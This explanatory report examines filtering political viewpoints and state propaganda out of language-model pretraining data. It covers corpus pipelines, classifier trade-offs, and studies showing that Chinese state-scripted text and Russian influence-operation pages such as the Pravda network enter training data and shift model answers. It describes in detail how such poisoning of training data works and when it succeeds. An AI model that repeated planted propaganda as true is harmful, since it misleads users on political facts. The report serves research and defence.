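# Filtering political viewpoints out of pretraining data: side effects and legitimacy

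## How training text is collected and filtered

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a very large collection of documents called a corpus. Developers discard most of the raw web before training, usually because a page is spam, a copy of another page, or mostly numbers. They can also discard text for political reasons, for example because it comes from a state broadcaster or argues a party's line. A rule or program that does this is called a political filter. It acts before the model exists, so people who use the finished model cannot see what the filter removed, and putting the text back requires further training.

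### From web page to corpus

An opinion column about a border dispute on a regional newspaper's website usually enters a model's training data through Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which developers build most open corpora. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Common Crawl as a series of monthly, partial snapshots of sites that a crawler can reach from a list of starting addresses, which a crowdsourcing effort first supplied in 2008. Wikis, news sites and blogs make up a larger share of the archive than they would of a random sample, and English is the dominant language, so an English-language newspaper that allows crawlers has a decent chance of being included.

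Developers differ in how they process pages after collecting them. One of the fullest public records comes from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that published its training data and code. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl snapshots spanning 2013 to 2024. Software removed each page's layout code and kept the readable text. It then checked the web address against a blocklist, a list of words or domains used to exclude any matching document. This blocklist targeted spam and adult sites, and it removed 0.9% of the pool. Cruder tests removed far more. Limits on length took out 40% of the pool, limits on symbols 22%, and a check for internal repetition another 12.5%, though a normal newspaper column should pass all of these filters.

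Next, a small classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, estimates the probability that the text is in English, and the column is discarded if the estimate is below 0.65. *FineWeb2* (2025), which documents a multilingual corpus, reports that about 40% of the documents extracted from Common Crawl are classified as English at the same cut-off. The filter was not designed as a political rule, but a corpus restricted to English excludes the entire Russian-language press, both state and independent.

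The next step removes duplicates. Exact copies alone made up two thirds of what remained of the Olmo 3 pool. Another pass finds near-copies, documents that share roughly 80% of their short word sequences, and keeps only the most recently crawled version. If fifty newspapers had run the column, one copy would be left. Deduplication should also thin out state-coordinated media (news that a government scripts or curates) where many outlets print the same script word for word, but rewritten versions would get through.

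The Olmo team sorted the remaining 9.7 billion documents into 24 topics, including "Politics", and gave each document a quality score. Within each topic they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the best text up to seven times. They set each topic's share by training many tiny models on different mixtures and checking which mixtures led to good scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and code. Pretraining used text from 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start. No step in the sequence tests for stance, meaning consistent support for or opposition to a policy.

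If an opinion column passes the filters, it is split into tokens, which are words and fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable next time. A single column among billions of documents has little effect, but patterns that recur across thousands of columns do affect the model, so a filter has to work on text in bulk.

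### Blocklists and classifiers

A blocklist is easy to apply, and anyone who can see it can dispute its entries. But a list of domains filters documents by source rather than content, so a few bad entries can wrongly remove many pages. The developers of RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, reused a list of about 4.6 million addresses originally meant to block sites at universities. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a trial on 832 million pages, of which 0.73% matched the list. Fewer than a hundred of the blocked domains were mistakes, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms, but they had thousands of pages each and accounted for a significant portion of the pages removed. The developers found these mistakes only by inspecting the most frequent matches by hand.

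A classifier filter scores the text of each document, say between 0 and 1, and drops the document if the score exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged documents that the filter was right to flag, and recall is the share of all target documents that it flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall but normally lowers precision, because the filter also removes more good text. Researchers often combine the two measures as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

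The trade-off is worse when the targeted text is rare. Suppose 10 million documents include 100,000 pieces of propaganda, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of everything else. It deletes 90,000 pieces of propaganda and 198,000 other documents, so fewer than a third of its deletions are correct, even though both of its error rates seem low.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a filter of this type to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had no labelled documents to test classifiers on, so they had Claude models write harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and harmful ones by answering questions from a test of weapons-related knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given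 a written description of the forbidden content, performed best of the six methods on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much. They instead used a far smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

The team also ran the two classifiers in sequence. Unexpectedly, models trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. This is a concern for political filters too, because a high score on tidy examples is weak evidence of performance on the web, and propaganda is probably harder to separate from ordinary opinion than weapons instructions are from other text.

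To measure the effect of the smaller classifier, the researchers pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on multiple-choice weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing yields 25%, so the margin over chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, the one-third reduction that Anthropic reports. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. The subjects most at risk from an over-aggressive threshold were harmless chemistry and biology, which most resemble the material being filtered. For a political filter, the subjects most at risk would be news reporting, history and ordinary argument.

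The effect is real but modest, and the unfiltered model was not far above guessing. The experiment removed technical information, so it provides no evidence about removing opinions.

### After pretraining

After pretraining, a model is called a base model and only continues the text it is given. Post-training, the later training that shapes how the model answers, turns it into an assistant. Olmo 3's post-training began with fine-tuning on example answers, followed by training on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

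The data for these stages are tiny compared with the corpus, but they also contain political content, and a corpus filter does not touch them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classifies 1.5% of the fine-tuning examples for OLMo 2, the previous generation, as left-leaning and 0.12% as right-leaning. The judgements about which answer is better can come from very few people. Ziems and colleagues cite a safety data set from Peking University that relied on 28 in-house annotators. So even if a filter removed the border column from the corpus, a few hundred example answers could reintroduce its argument or introduce the opposing one.

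Many chatbots also search the live web when answering, and the pages they retrieve are added to the model's input. Filtering the training corpus doesn't remove these pages, so a chatbot could still quote an article that its developer had deleted before training. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages according to whether each supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the supporting pages, since such material also appears on mainstream sites.

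### Knowing, describing and favouring

Suppose a developer removes every opinion column that takes one side of a border dispute. The model might then lack a fact, such as the date of the treaty that drew the border. It might lose the ability to set out that side's case as its supporters would. Or it might stop favouring that side when a user asks a neutral question. There is good reason to expect deletion to affect these three things differently.

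Facts tend to survive filtering because they appear in many documents. If a filter removes one side's columns, a treaty's date will still appear in encyclopaedias and the other side's columns. But blocklisting an outlet removes facts that only it reported. *Position* (2026), a paper on how methods for controlling AI models could serve censors, says that keyword and domain filters can more easily remove specific facts or historical events, while removing abstract concepts or viewpoints requires filters that rely on trained models.

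To describe a position well, a model needs examples of the strongest arguments for it. If a filter removed one side's writing, the remaining text would still describe that side's position, because opponents quote and paraphrase each other, but the descriptions would come from its critics. The model would likely be able to name the position but would argue it badly.

Which views a model favours should depend more on their proportions in the training text. Removing one side tilts the remaining text towards the other, even if nobody intends it. Post-training may then hide or reverse the resulting tilt in the model, or teach the model to decline to take sides. A change in which views the model favours is therefore the hardest of the three to trace back to a deletion.

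Anthropic's multiple-choice questions measured only what the model knew. Chen and colleagues suggest in their closing remarks that deleting texts that explain or encourage misconduct by AI systems might make models both less capable of it and less inclined to it, but they did not test this.

A weapons filter also has a different purpose, since it succeeds when the model knows less. Most people who want state propaganda removed from a corpus presumably still want the model to know what the propaganda claims and to explain it when asked, without repeating it as true. Deleting documents is too imprecise for this, because the same document teaches the model what the propaganda claims, how to explain it, and to repeat it as true.

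### Deliberate filters and by-products

Some developers deliberately filter political content. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that, for all languages in its model's training data, the Latvian company Tilde blocked domains with a record of disinformation, including sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted for links to Russian state-controlled media. The company then filtered Russian-language text again by topic, arguing that Russian law suppresses alternative views on those topics, so Russian-language web text about them disproportionately reflects one state-endorsed view.

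Much of the political change in a corpus happens without any such decision. A quality filter drops documents that look badly written, repetitive or uninformative, and in practice "quality" often means resemblance to some sample that the developers liked. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, labelled a cleaned web corpus by topic and format and then checked what two widely used quality filters retained:

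| Share of the corpus | Before filtering | After a filter for educational value | After a filter for resemblance to a reference set, mostly chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (topic) | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| News articles (format) | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections (format) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

The filter in the last column increased the share of politics by more than half and cut the share of news articles by more than half. Its political text may well contain less reporting and more commentary than before, but the figures do not break politics down by format or show which side gained. The choice of benchmark also affects the share of politics. Wettig and colleagues calculated the best mixture of topics for two standard tests, and politics made up 9.6% of the mixture for a test of academic knowledge and 5.5% for a test of common sense.

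Filters meant to reduce abusive language can also remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl. One widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men.

Developers who deliberately filter out political viewpoints can explain why, but when other filtering removes those viewpoints as a by-product, there may be nobody who knows it happened. Outsiders can rarely check for either kind of removal. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 items of information about pretraining. The 27 releases that offered the model's weights but limited access to data and code met 5.19 items on average, and none gave an adequate breakdown of the corpus by domain.

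Anyone who runs or judges a political filter needs to know who decides which text to remove, and with what authority. They also need to know how the removal changes the model, which requires separate tests of whether the model has learned about a viewpoint, can describe it, and favours it. They must also decide at which stage to act, because a developer who dislikes a model's output about a border dispute could remove opinion columns about it from the pretraining data, change the post-training, or control what the chatbot retrieves when it searches.

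## Measuring the political text in a corpus and its influence on models

Before deleting propaganda from a corpus, a developer should check whether deletion would change the model's answers. The propaganda may be too rare to affect them. The model may not retain it, or may retain the wording without answering differently. Even if the propaganda does affect the answers, deleting it may make no difference, because the remaining text could influence them in the same way.

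The most thorough evidence on these points concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2026) reports six linked studies. The studies trace text from government scripts into a training corpus, then look for its wording in finished models and for its influence on their answers. The researchers concede that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

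### Counting state-coordinated text

The researchers searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl, which includes 189 million Chinese documents. To recognise state-coordinated media, they used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine and carries officially approved news.

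They then compared the runs of five consecutive words in each CulturaX document with those in the samples. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 0 when two documents have no such run in common and 1 when they have the same runs in the same proportions. They counted scores of 0.2 or higher as matches, a low threshold that allows for the menus and advertisements on web pages. Two research assistants checked document pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of these pairs involved copying, and the other 94.8%.

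About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, but was close to the average among documents about football and the weather. The overall share is therefore a poor guide to whether there is a problem. A developer needs the share among documents on the propaganda's subjects, because the model learns about those subjects from these documents.

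The researchers also say that state-coordinated documents are 41 times as common in the corpus as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but this comparison is less solid. They counted state-coordinated documents by matching their wording, which includes copies on any site, but counted Wikipedia documents only at Wikipedia's own web addresses. When they matched Wikipedia's articles by wording too, 0.13% of the corpus matched, and the ratio fell to about 12. The team's article for general readers, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* in Good Authority, gives only the larger figure.

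In the study, 12.2% of matched documents came from a known government or Chinese news site, which may be the most important figure for anyone planning a filter. The ten domains with the most matches held only about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matched documents, and they included a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The 12.2% is probably an underestimate, because the researchers' list of sites was incomplete, but a blocklist of official domains would clearly leave most of this text in place.

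Most of the matched documents shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, often on a page that combined several unrelated items. The researchers think this is mainly because standard official phrasing has spread across the Chinese internet, and that direct copying of scripted articles is less common. So the 1.64% measures how widely the state's wording has spread, not how many documents are propaganda articles. A critical essay that quoted an official statement at length could also match.

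The total also depends on what counts as state media. When the researchers matched a sample of the corpus against 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the main evening television news, they found higher rates on every subject, including football and the weather. Xinhua reports plenty of ordinary news, so a filter built on this wider definition would delete much more text that is not propaganda.

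### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning text

Party-political opinion rarely comes from a script, so researchers have to judge what each document argues. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Tanise Ceron and three colleagues drew random samples from training data and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label included everything with no political content. The paper's current version covers the open model families Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

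| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
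| Pairs of better and worse answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The margin is widest in post-training data, although those data contain less political text overall. A developer who filtered the pretraining corpus to reduce the imbalance in Olmo 3 would therefore be working on the less lopsided data.

It's less clear that the imbalance is a fault. Nobody has established what the right ratio would be, and Ceron and colleagues say they aren't arguing for equal shares. The labels also follow American party lines, because the labelling models were told to treat "left" as Democratic or progressive and "right" as Republican or conservative. The same documents might split differently between left and right in a country where the main parties all support public health insurance.

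To check their results without judging the documents' content, the researchers looked at which news outlets the political documents came from. Between 80% and 86% of the documents they could trace to a list of 94 American outlets came from left-leaning ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning.

### From the archive into the model

Crawlers and developers' filters keep some propaganda out of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl for pages from several known influence operations.

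One of these was the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish in enormous volume. Common Crawl held 37 pages from its English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a list of its pages, making them easy to collect. Each monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so 40,000 would be only about one page in 50,000 of a single crawl. DFRLab predicts that the material will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the audit did not test any model's answers.

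The lab did test whether a model had memorised text from the operations. It gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, and checked whether the model continued with the rest of the article. The model's training data end in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the lab could not run this test on Pravda. Other operations gave mixed results:

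- RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published an article in January 2023 about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.
- Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 archived pages from one of its sites. The model reproduced none of the text that the lab tried.
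- Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, built its pages so that a script loads the text after the page opens. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, and the pages that the lab checked in the archive had no article text in them.

Some text from Glassbridge's sites did reach the model's training data. The sites also carried paid press releases as plain text, and the model could reproduce one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost verbatim. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that the pages never reached Meta's training data, but the model could also have trained on them without memorising them, as happens with most training text.

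The number of a network's pages in Common Crawl is a poor measure of how much of its text a model trained on. Developers can measure this better than outsiders because they can search their own corpus after extraction and filtering have removed pages without text.

Companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret, so outsiders have to rely on what the models have memorised. Waight and colleagues chose the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated text and the 1,000 most typical of the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the continuation into the real ending.

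Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases. They did at least as well on these as on the ordinary web phrases, even though the ordinary phrases included some of the most copied sentences on the Chinese web, such as the notice that reprinting an article does not imply agreement with it. The percentages do not measure how much propaganda the models memorised overall, because the researchers chose phrases that recur often.

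Some of the phrases were also official slogans, which a model could pick up from foreign newspapers or academic papers. The researchers therefore tried randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely printed scripted articles. The models reproduced some of those too, so their training data very probably included at least some of the scripted text.

The team has since repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion site, reports higher rates, and Messing, the co-author who built the site, describes the effect as far larger than before. Part of the increase may come from changes in the method. The new models were told more strictly to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to 256 tokens, up from 64. The new scoring also uses the best match anywhere in the continuation, so longer continuations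 have more chances to match. Comparing two kinds of phrase within one model avoids most of these problems, and in that comparison state-coordinated phrases still score at least as high as general web text.

### Adding scripted news to a model

A model can recite an official slogan and still describe the government critically. To find out whether state text changes a model's answers, researchers have to change the training text. Training many large models from scratch on different mixtures would be ideal but far too expensive, so Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents.

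They did this separately with three collections of up to 64,000 documents each. One contained government-scripted news. Another contained unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. The third was a random sample of CulturaX with the state-coordinated documents removed. They then fine-tuned every version of the model on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning, and picked the answer more favourable to China.

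If the extra text had no effect, the retrained model would win about half of these comparisons. After 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80% of them when the questions were in Chinese. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but by less. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result. Both collections covered similar events in the same language and under the same state control, so something in the scripted articles must have added to the effect.

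The change was large enough to reverse the answer to one question, whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the model trained on general web text answered yes. The model trained on scripted news answered no and described China as a democracy. The model trained on unscripted state news also answered no, but described the political system as a hybrid.

This is the only one of the six studies that manipulates the training data, so the causal argument rests mostly on it. Several features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. The model trained on the Chinese documents last, and the researchers point out that later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The model also had few other Chinese documents to offset their influence. The scripted articles came one after another, whereas at the rate found in CulturaX, 6,400 matching documents would be scattered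 among about 384,000 others.

The 80% figure is also limited because it measures how often an answer was more favourable but doesn't measure by how much. A model whose every answer shifted very slightly would score 100%, so the researchers also rated answers on an absolute scale. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and with fine-tuning in Chinese. These repeats address some of the objections, but not those about the order or concentration of the added text.

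The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages. It was fairly strong in Japanese, which shares many tokens with Chinese, and there was some effect in English. A developer who tested a political filter only in the language of the deleted text would miss some of its effects.

### Comparing answers across languages

If training on Chinese state media has influenced commercial models, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. People outside the companies cannot change the models' training data, but they can test this prediction by asking the same question in both languages.

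In a preregistered study, Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in English and Chinese. They translated the answers so that raters could not tell the original language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. The raters chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the raters were not simply responding to a more positive tone in Chinese.

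They then used language models as judges to extend the evaluation. On questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese version more often for the more capable model in each family. The rate was 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and it was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

Questions from real users gave the same result. The researchers used 822 questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They estimate that 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. In about half of those, the user asked the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or work document. A favourable slant may therefore reach readers in text that carries the user's name.

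The last of the six studies looks beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, so each country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked models 4,941 questions about these countries. For countries with a less free press, the models gave more favourable answers in the national language than in English. For those with the freest press, there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages.

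These countries differ in more than press freedom. Turkmen and Tajik, for instance, have far less text on the web than Swedish or Danish, and developers may put less post-training effort into them. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages with little training text. The comparison also can't separate the effect of what a government published from the effect of what it stopped others from publishing, and a filter can act only on the former.

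The influence extends beyond propaganda. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies also affect models' answers in their national languages. A filter that targeted standardised official wording could remove these agencies' text too.

Web search may also cause a chatbot's political answers to differ between languages. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that 11 chatbots with web search repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attributed the gap to the sources and systems that the chatbots rely on in each language. A developer who finds such a gap should repeat the test with web search switched off before concluding that the corpus caused it.

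The gap has persisted across several generations of models. *Model Audit*, another page on the companion site, covers nine models that were recent when the paper came out, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine answered more favourably about China in Chinese. Messing also reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, including China. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

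Comparing a model's answers in two languages can show that it is inconsistent, but a model equally slanted in both would pass the test. In one of the newer results, judges preferred the Chinese answers of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, only 59% of the time. The gap was small because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China.

The newer figures also depend on how refusals are handled. The original paper sent refusals to the judges along with other answers, but the companion site drops any question that a model refused in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, this excluded 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. Refusing to discuss a national leader can itself be a political choice, and dropping these questions removes that choice from the results.

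### Eight policy areas and one correlation

Ceron and colleagues scored the stances of each corpus and of the models in the same eight policy areas, then checked whether the two sets of scores were correlated.

For a corpus, the score in one policy area is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* is the number of sampled documents that support the policy and *O* the number that oppose it. In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 313 opposed it, so the score is 748 / 1,374, or 0.54. A score of 1 would mean that every document with a position was in favour.

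The researchers tested the models with 239 statements from questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They put each statement to a model in 72 wordings and sampled 30 answers to each, because models' answers often change with the wording. They averaged the answers into a score between −1 and 1 for each policy area.

Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the average correlation was 0.88. It was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining corpus, and 0.96 after fine-tuning on example answers. The base model's stances already leaned the same way as the finished assistant's, which suggests that post-training did not create the lean. For Pythia and the Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers.

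These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight points. At that sample size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and the confidence intervals are wide. For Falcon 2, the estimate is 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings also come from the Olmo 3 family, so the seven results are not independent.

The eight policy areas are not independent. The left usually supports four of the policies, such as a larger welfare state, and the right usually supports the other four, such as tighter limits on migration. Every corpus favoured the first four and opposed the rest, so a model that leaned left for any reason, including its post-training, would correlate highly with every corpus.

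The corpora are so similar that the method can hardly distinguish them. The stance scores of RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997. Falcon 2 has a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, which implies that its correlation with the Pile is between about 0.84 and 0.91, even though it did not train on the Pile. A high correlation with a model's own corpus would be much better evidence of that corpus's influence if the model's correlation with other corpora were low.

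A language model labelled the documents' stance, a task on which two human annotators agreed only moderately. If that model had a political lean, it could have shifted the corpus scores towards the pattern that language models tend to share.

It would still be surprising if the training data had no influence on a model's political answers, and the Llama 2 experiment is direct evidence that political text can change them. But a developer cannot use the correlation to predict how much a model would change if a tenth of the left-leaning documents were removed. The researchers describe their result as "associative rather than causal" and leave experiments that modify the data to future work.

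### Adding text and removing it

These studies count political text, look for traces of it in finished models, or add more of it. None trains a large model with the political text removed. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't fully substitute for a model that never trained on state-controlled media. Someone deciding on a filter needs a comparison with such a model, and there are reasons to doubt that removing the text would simply reverse the Llama 2 result.

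A small amount of political text may be enough to influence a model. Most of the measured effect in the Llama 2 experiment appeared within the first 6,400 articles. Even a very good filter that found 90% of the 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX would leave 310,000 in place, about 48 times that number. Those documents would be far more diluted than the articles in the experiment, so the effect might still shrink a great deal, but not necessarily by 90%.

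Training Llama 2 on unscripted state news or on ordinary Chinese web text also made its answers more favourable to the Chinese government. A filter that deleted only scripted articles would keep both kinds of text, and a developer who wanted to train on the same amount of Chinese would have to add more of them. Deleting official articles increases the share of critical writing in what is left, but it cannot add the criticism that censors removed or that people were afraid to publish.

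Removing state-coordinated text can also remove facts that a model needs to answer users' questions. For some leaders and institutions, nearly a quarter of the Chinese documents match such text, and those documents presumably contain many of the dates, appointments and decisions that a user might ask about. The Llama 2 experiment would not reveal this loss, because it added text instead of removing it and did not test the model's recall of facts.

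Based on existing evidence, removing a large amount of state-coordinated text would probably make a model somewhat less favourable to the government that coordinated it, at least in that government's language. There is no usable estimate of how large this change would be or what else the model would lose.

Anthropic's test of its weapons filter already used most of the design needed for the missing experiment. A political version could start with the open Chinese documents in CulturaX and train one model on all of them and another without those that match state-coordinated wording, keeping the total amount of text equal. It would also need a third model, trained after deleting the same number of documents on the same political subjects but without that wording. If the second and third models differed from the first in the same way, the cause would be the loss of political text in general,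 not the removal of propaganda in particular.

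## Writing a definition of propaganda that a filter can apply

Removing propaganda from a corpus requires a written rule precise enough that two people applying it to the same document usually reach the same decision. Scholars have been defining propaganda for about a century, but mostly to explain how it works on people. Their definitions tend to depend on the author's intentions or the text's effects, which a reader cannot see on a web page.

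Four documents are useful for comparing definitions:

- a health ministry's page urging parents to vaccinate their children against measles
- a state broadcaster's accurate report of an earthquake
- a political party's election manifesto
- a story praising a new farm policy, which a government publicity office wrote and a commercial newspaper printed as its own reporting

Most people would probably want a propaganda filter to remove the scripted story and keep the vaccine page. They would disagree more about the other two.

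### What scholars mean by the word

The word "propaganda" dates from the 17th century, when it referred to spreading the Catholic faith, and it soon became pejorative. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) give this history in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, which describes a competition to build propaganda detectors. They also quote the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which in 1938 defined propaganda as expression "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions" towards predetermined ends. That definition covers the vaccine page, the manifesto and the scripted story, as well as every advertisement and most newspaper editorials.

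Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, in their textbook *Propaganda & Persuasion*, define propaganda as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour in ways that serve the propagandist. They distinguish it from persuasion, which tries to meet the needs of both the persuader and the audience. The scripted story is propaganda under this definition, while the vaccine page is probably persuasion, because the parents and their children benefit. The earthquake report could be either, because Jowett and O'Donnell recognise "white" propaganda, which is mostly accurate, comes from an openly named source, and builds trust the source can use later.

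The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word much more broadly. In *Propaganda* (1962), he applied it to the methods organised groups use to enlist masses of people in their aims, and argued that accurate facts often serve this purpose better than lies. He also applied it to the slow spread of a society's way of life through films, advertising and schooling, which can happen without anyone planning it. A filter based on his definition could remove all four documents and much of the rest of the web.

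In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the American philosopher Jason Stanley defines propaganda as communication that presents itself as serving a political ideal and either advances that ideal by emotional or other non-rational means or damages it. The scripted story damages an ideal because it passes for independent journalism and makes independent journalism harder to trust. A vaccine page that frightens parents might count as advancing an ideal by emotional means. To apply this definition, annotators would have to judge which ideal each of billions of documents invokes and what the document does to that ideal.

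Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" in their study of Chinese state text in training data because people can use it as a "political cudgel" against media they oppose. They instead use the term "state-coordinated media", which depends on whether a government scripted or selected the text, not on intentions or effects. Whether a government did so is difficult to find out, but it is a question of fact.

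### Who published it

The simplest rule is a blocklist of web domains. It needs a criterion for listing outlets, such as government ownership or a rating firm's assessment, though critics dispute those assessments. A blocklist works well for sites that publish little except one government's official positions.

But propagandistic outlets also publish objective articles to gain credibility, and respected outlets occasionally push an agenda, as *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) points out. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) regard the errors that come from labelling articles by outlet as tolerable, citing an earlier finding that the labels of individual articles differed from their outlet's label in only 3.11% of cases. That figure is for left, centre and right leanings in American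 news, so it is weak evidence about propaganda labels.

One of Volf and Simko's datasets labelled every article with its outlet's political leaning. Their best detector of political text classed about two thirds of those articles as non-political, and when they read examples, most were indeed non-political. A blocklist of state broadcasters would likewise delete sport and weather reports, and it would miss most of the state-coordinated Chinese text in CulturaX, which came from other sites.

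### Which persuasion techniques it uses

Another approach is to look for rhetorical techniques, such as loaded language, appeals to fear and flag-waving. Da San Martino and colleagues listed 18 of them in 2019 and had professional annotators mark every instance in 451 news articles, which took 395 hours. A classifier trained on such labels can assess text from unknown publishers and identify the passages that led to its decision.

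"Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles" (Da San Martino et al., 2019) includes only techniques that a reader can recognise without consulting other sources. It excludes "card stacking", the selective use of facts, because detecting it requires a comparison with other accounts. A filter based on these techniques would miss a broadcaster that accurately reports every hospital opening but never mentions a closure.

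The larger problem is that ordinary politics uses the same techniques. The examples in the 2020 competition include a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus "Public Enemy Number 1" (name-calling), lines from Martin Luther King's most famous speech (repetition), and a news sentence reporting that Donald Trump had tweeted "BUILD THE WALL!" (slogan). A filter that removed the Trump example would remove reporting about a slogan along with the slogan.

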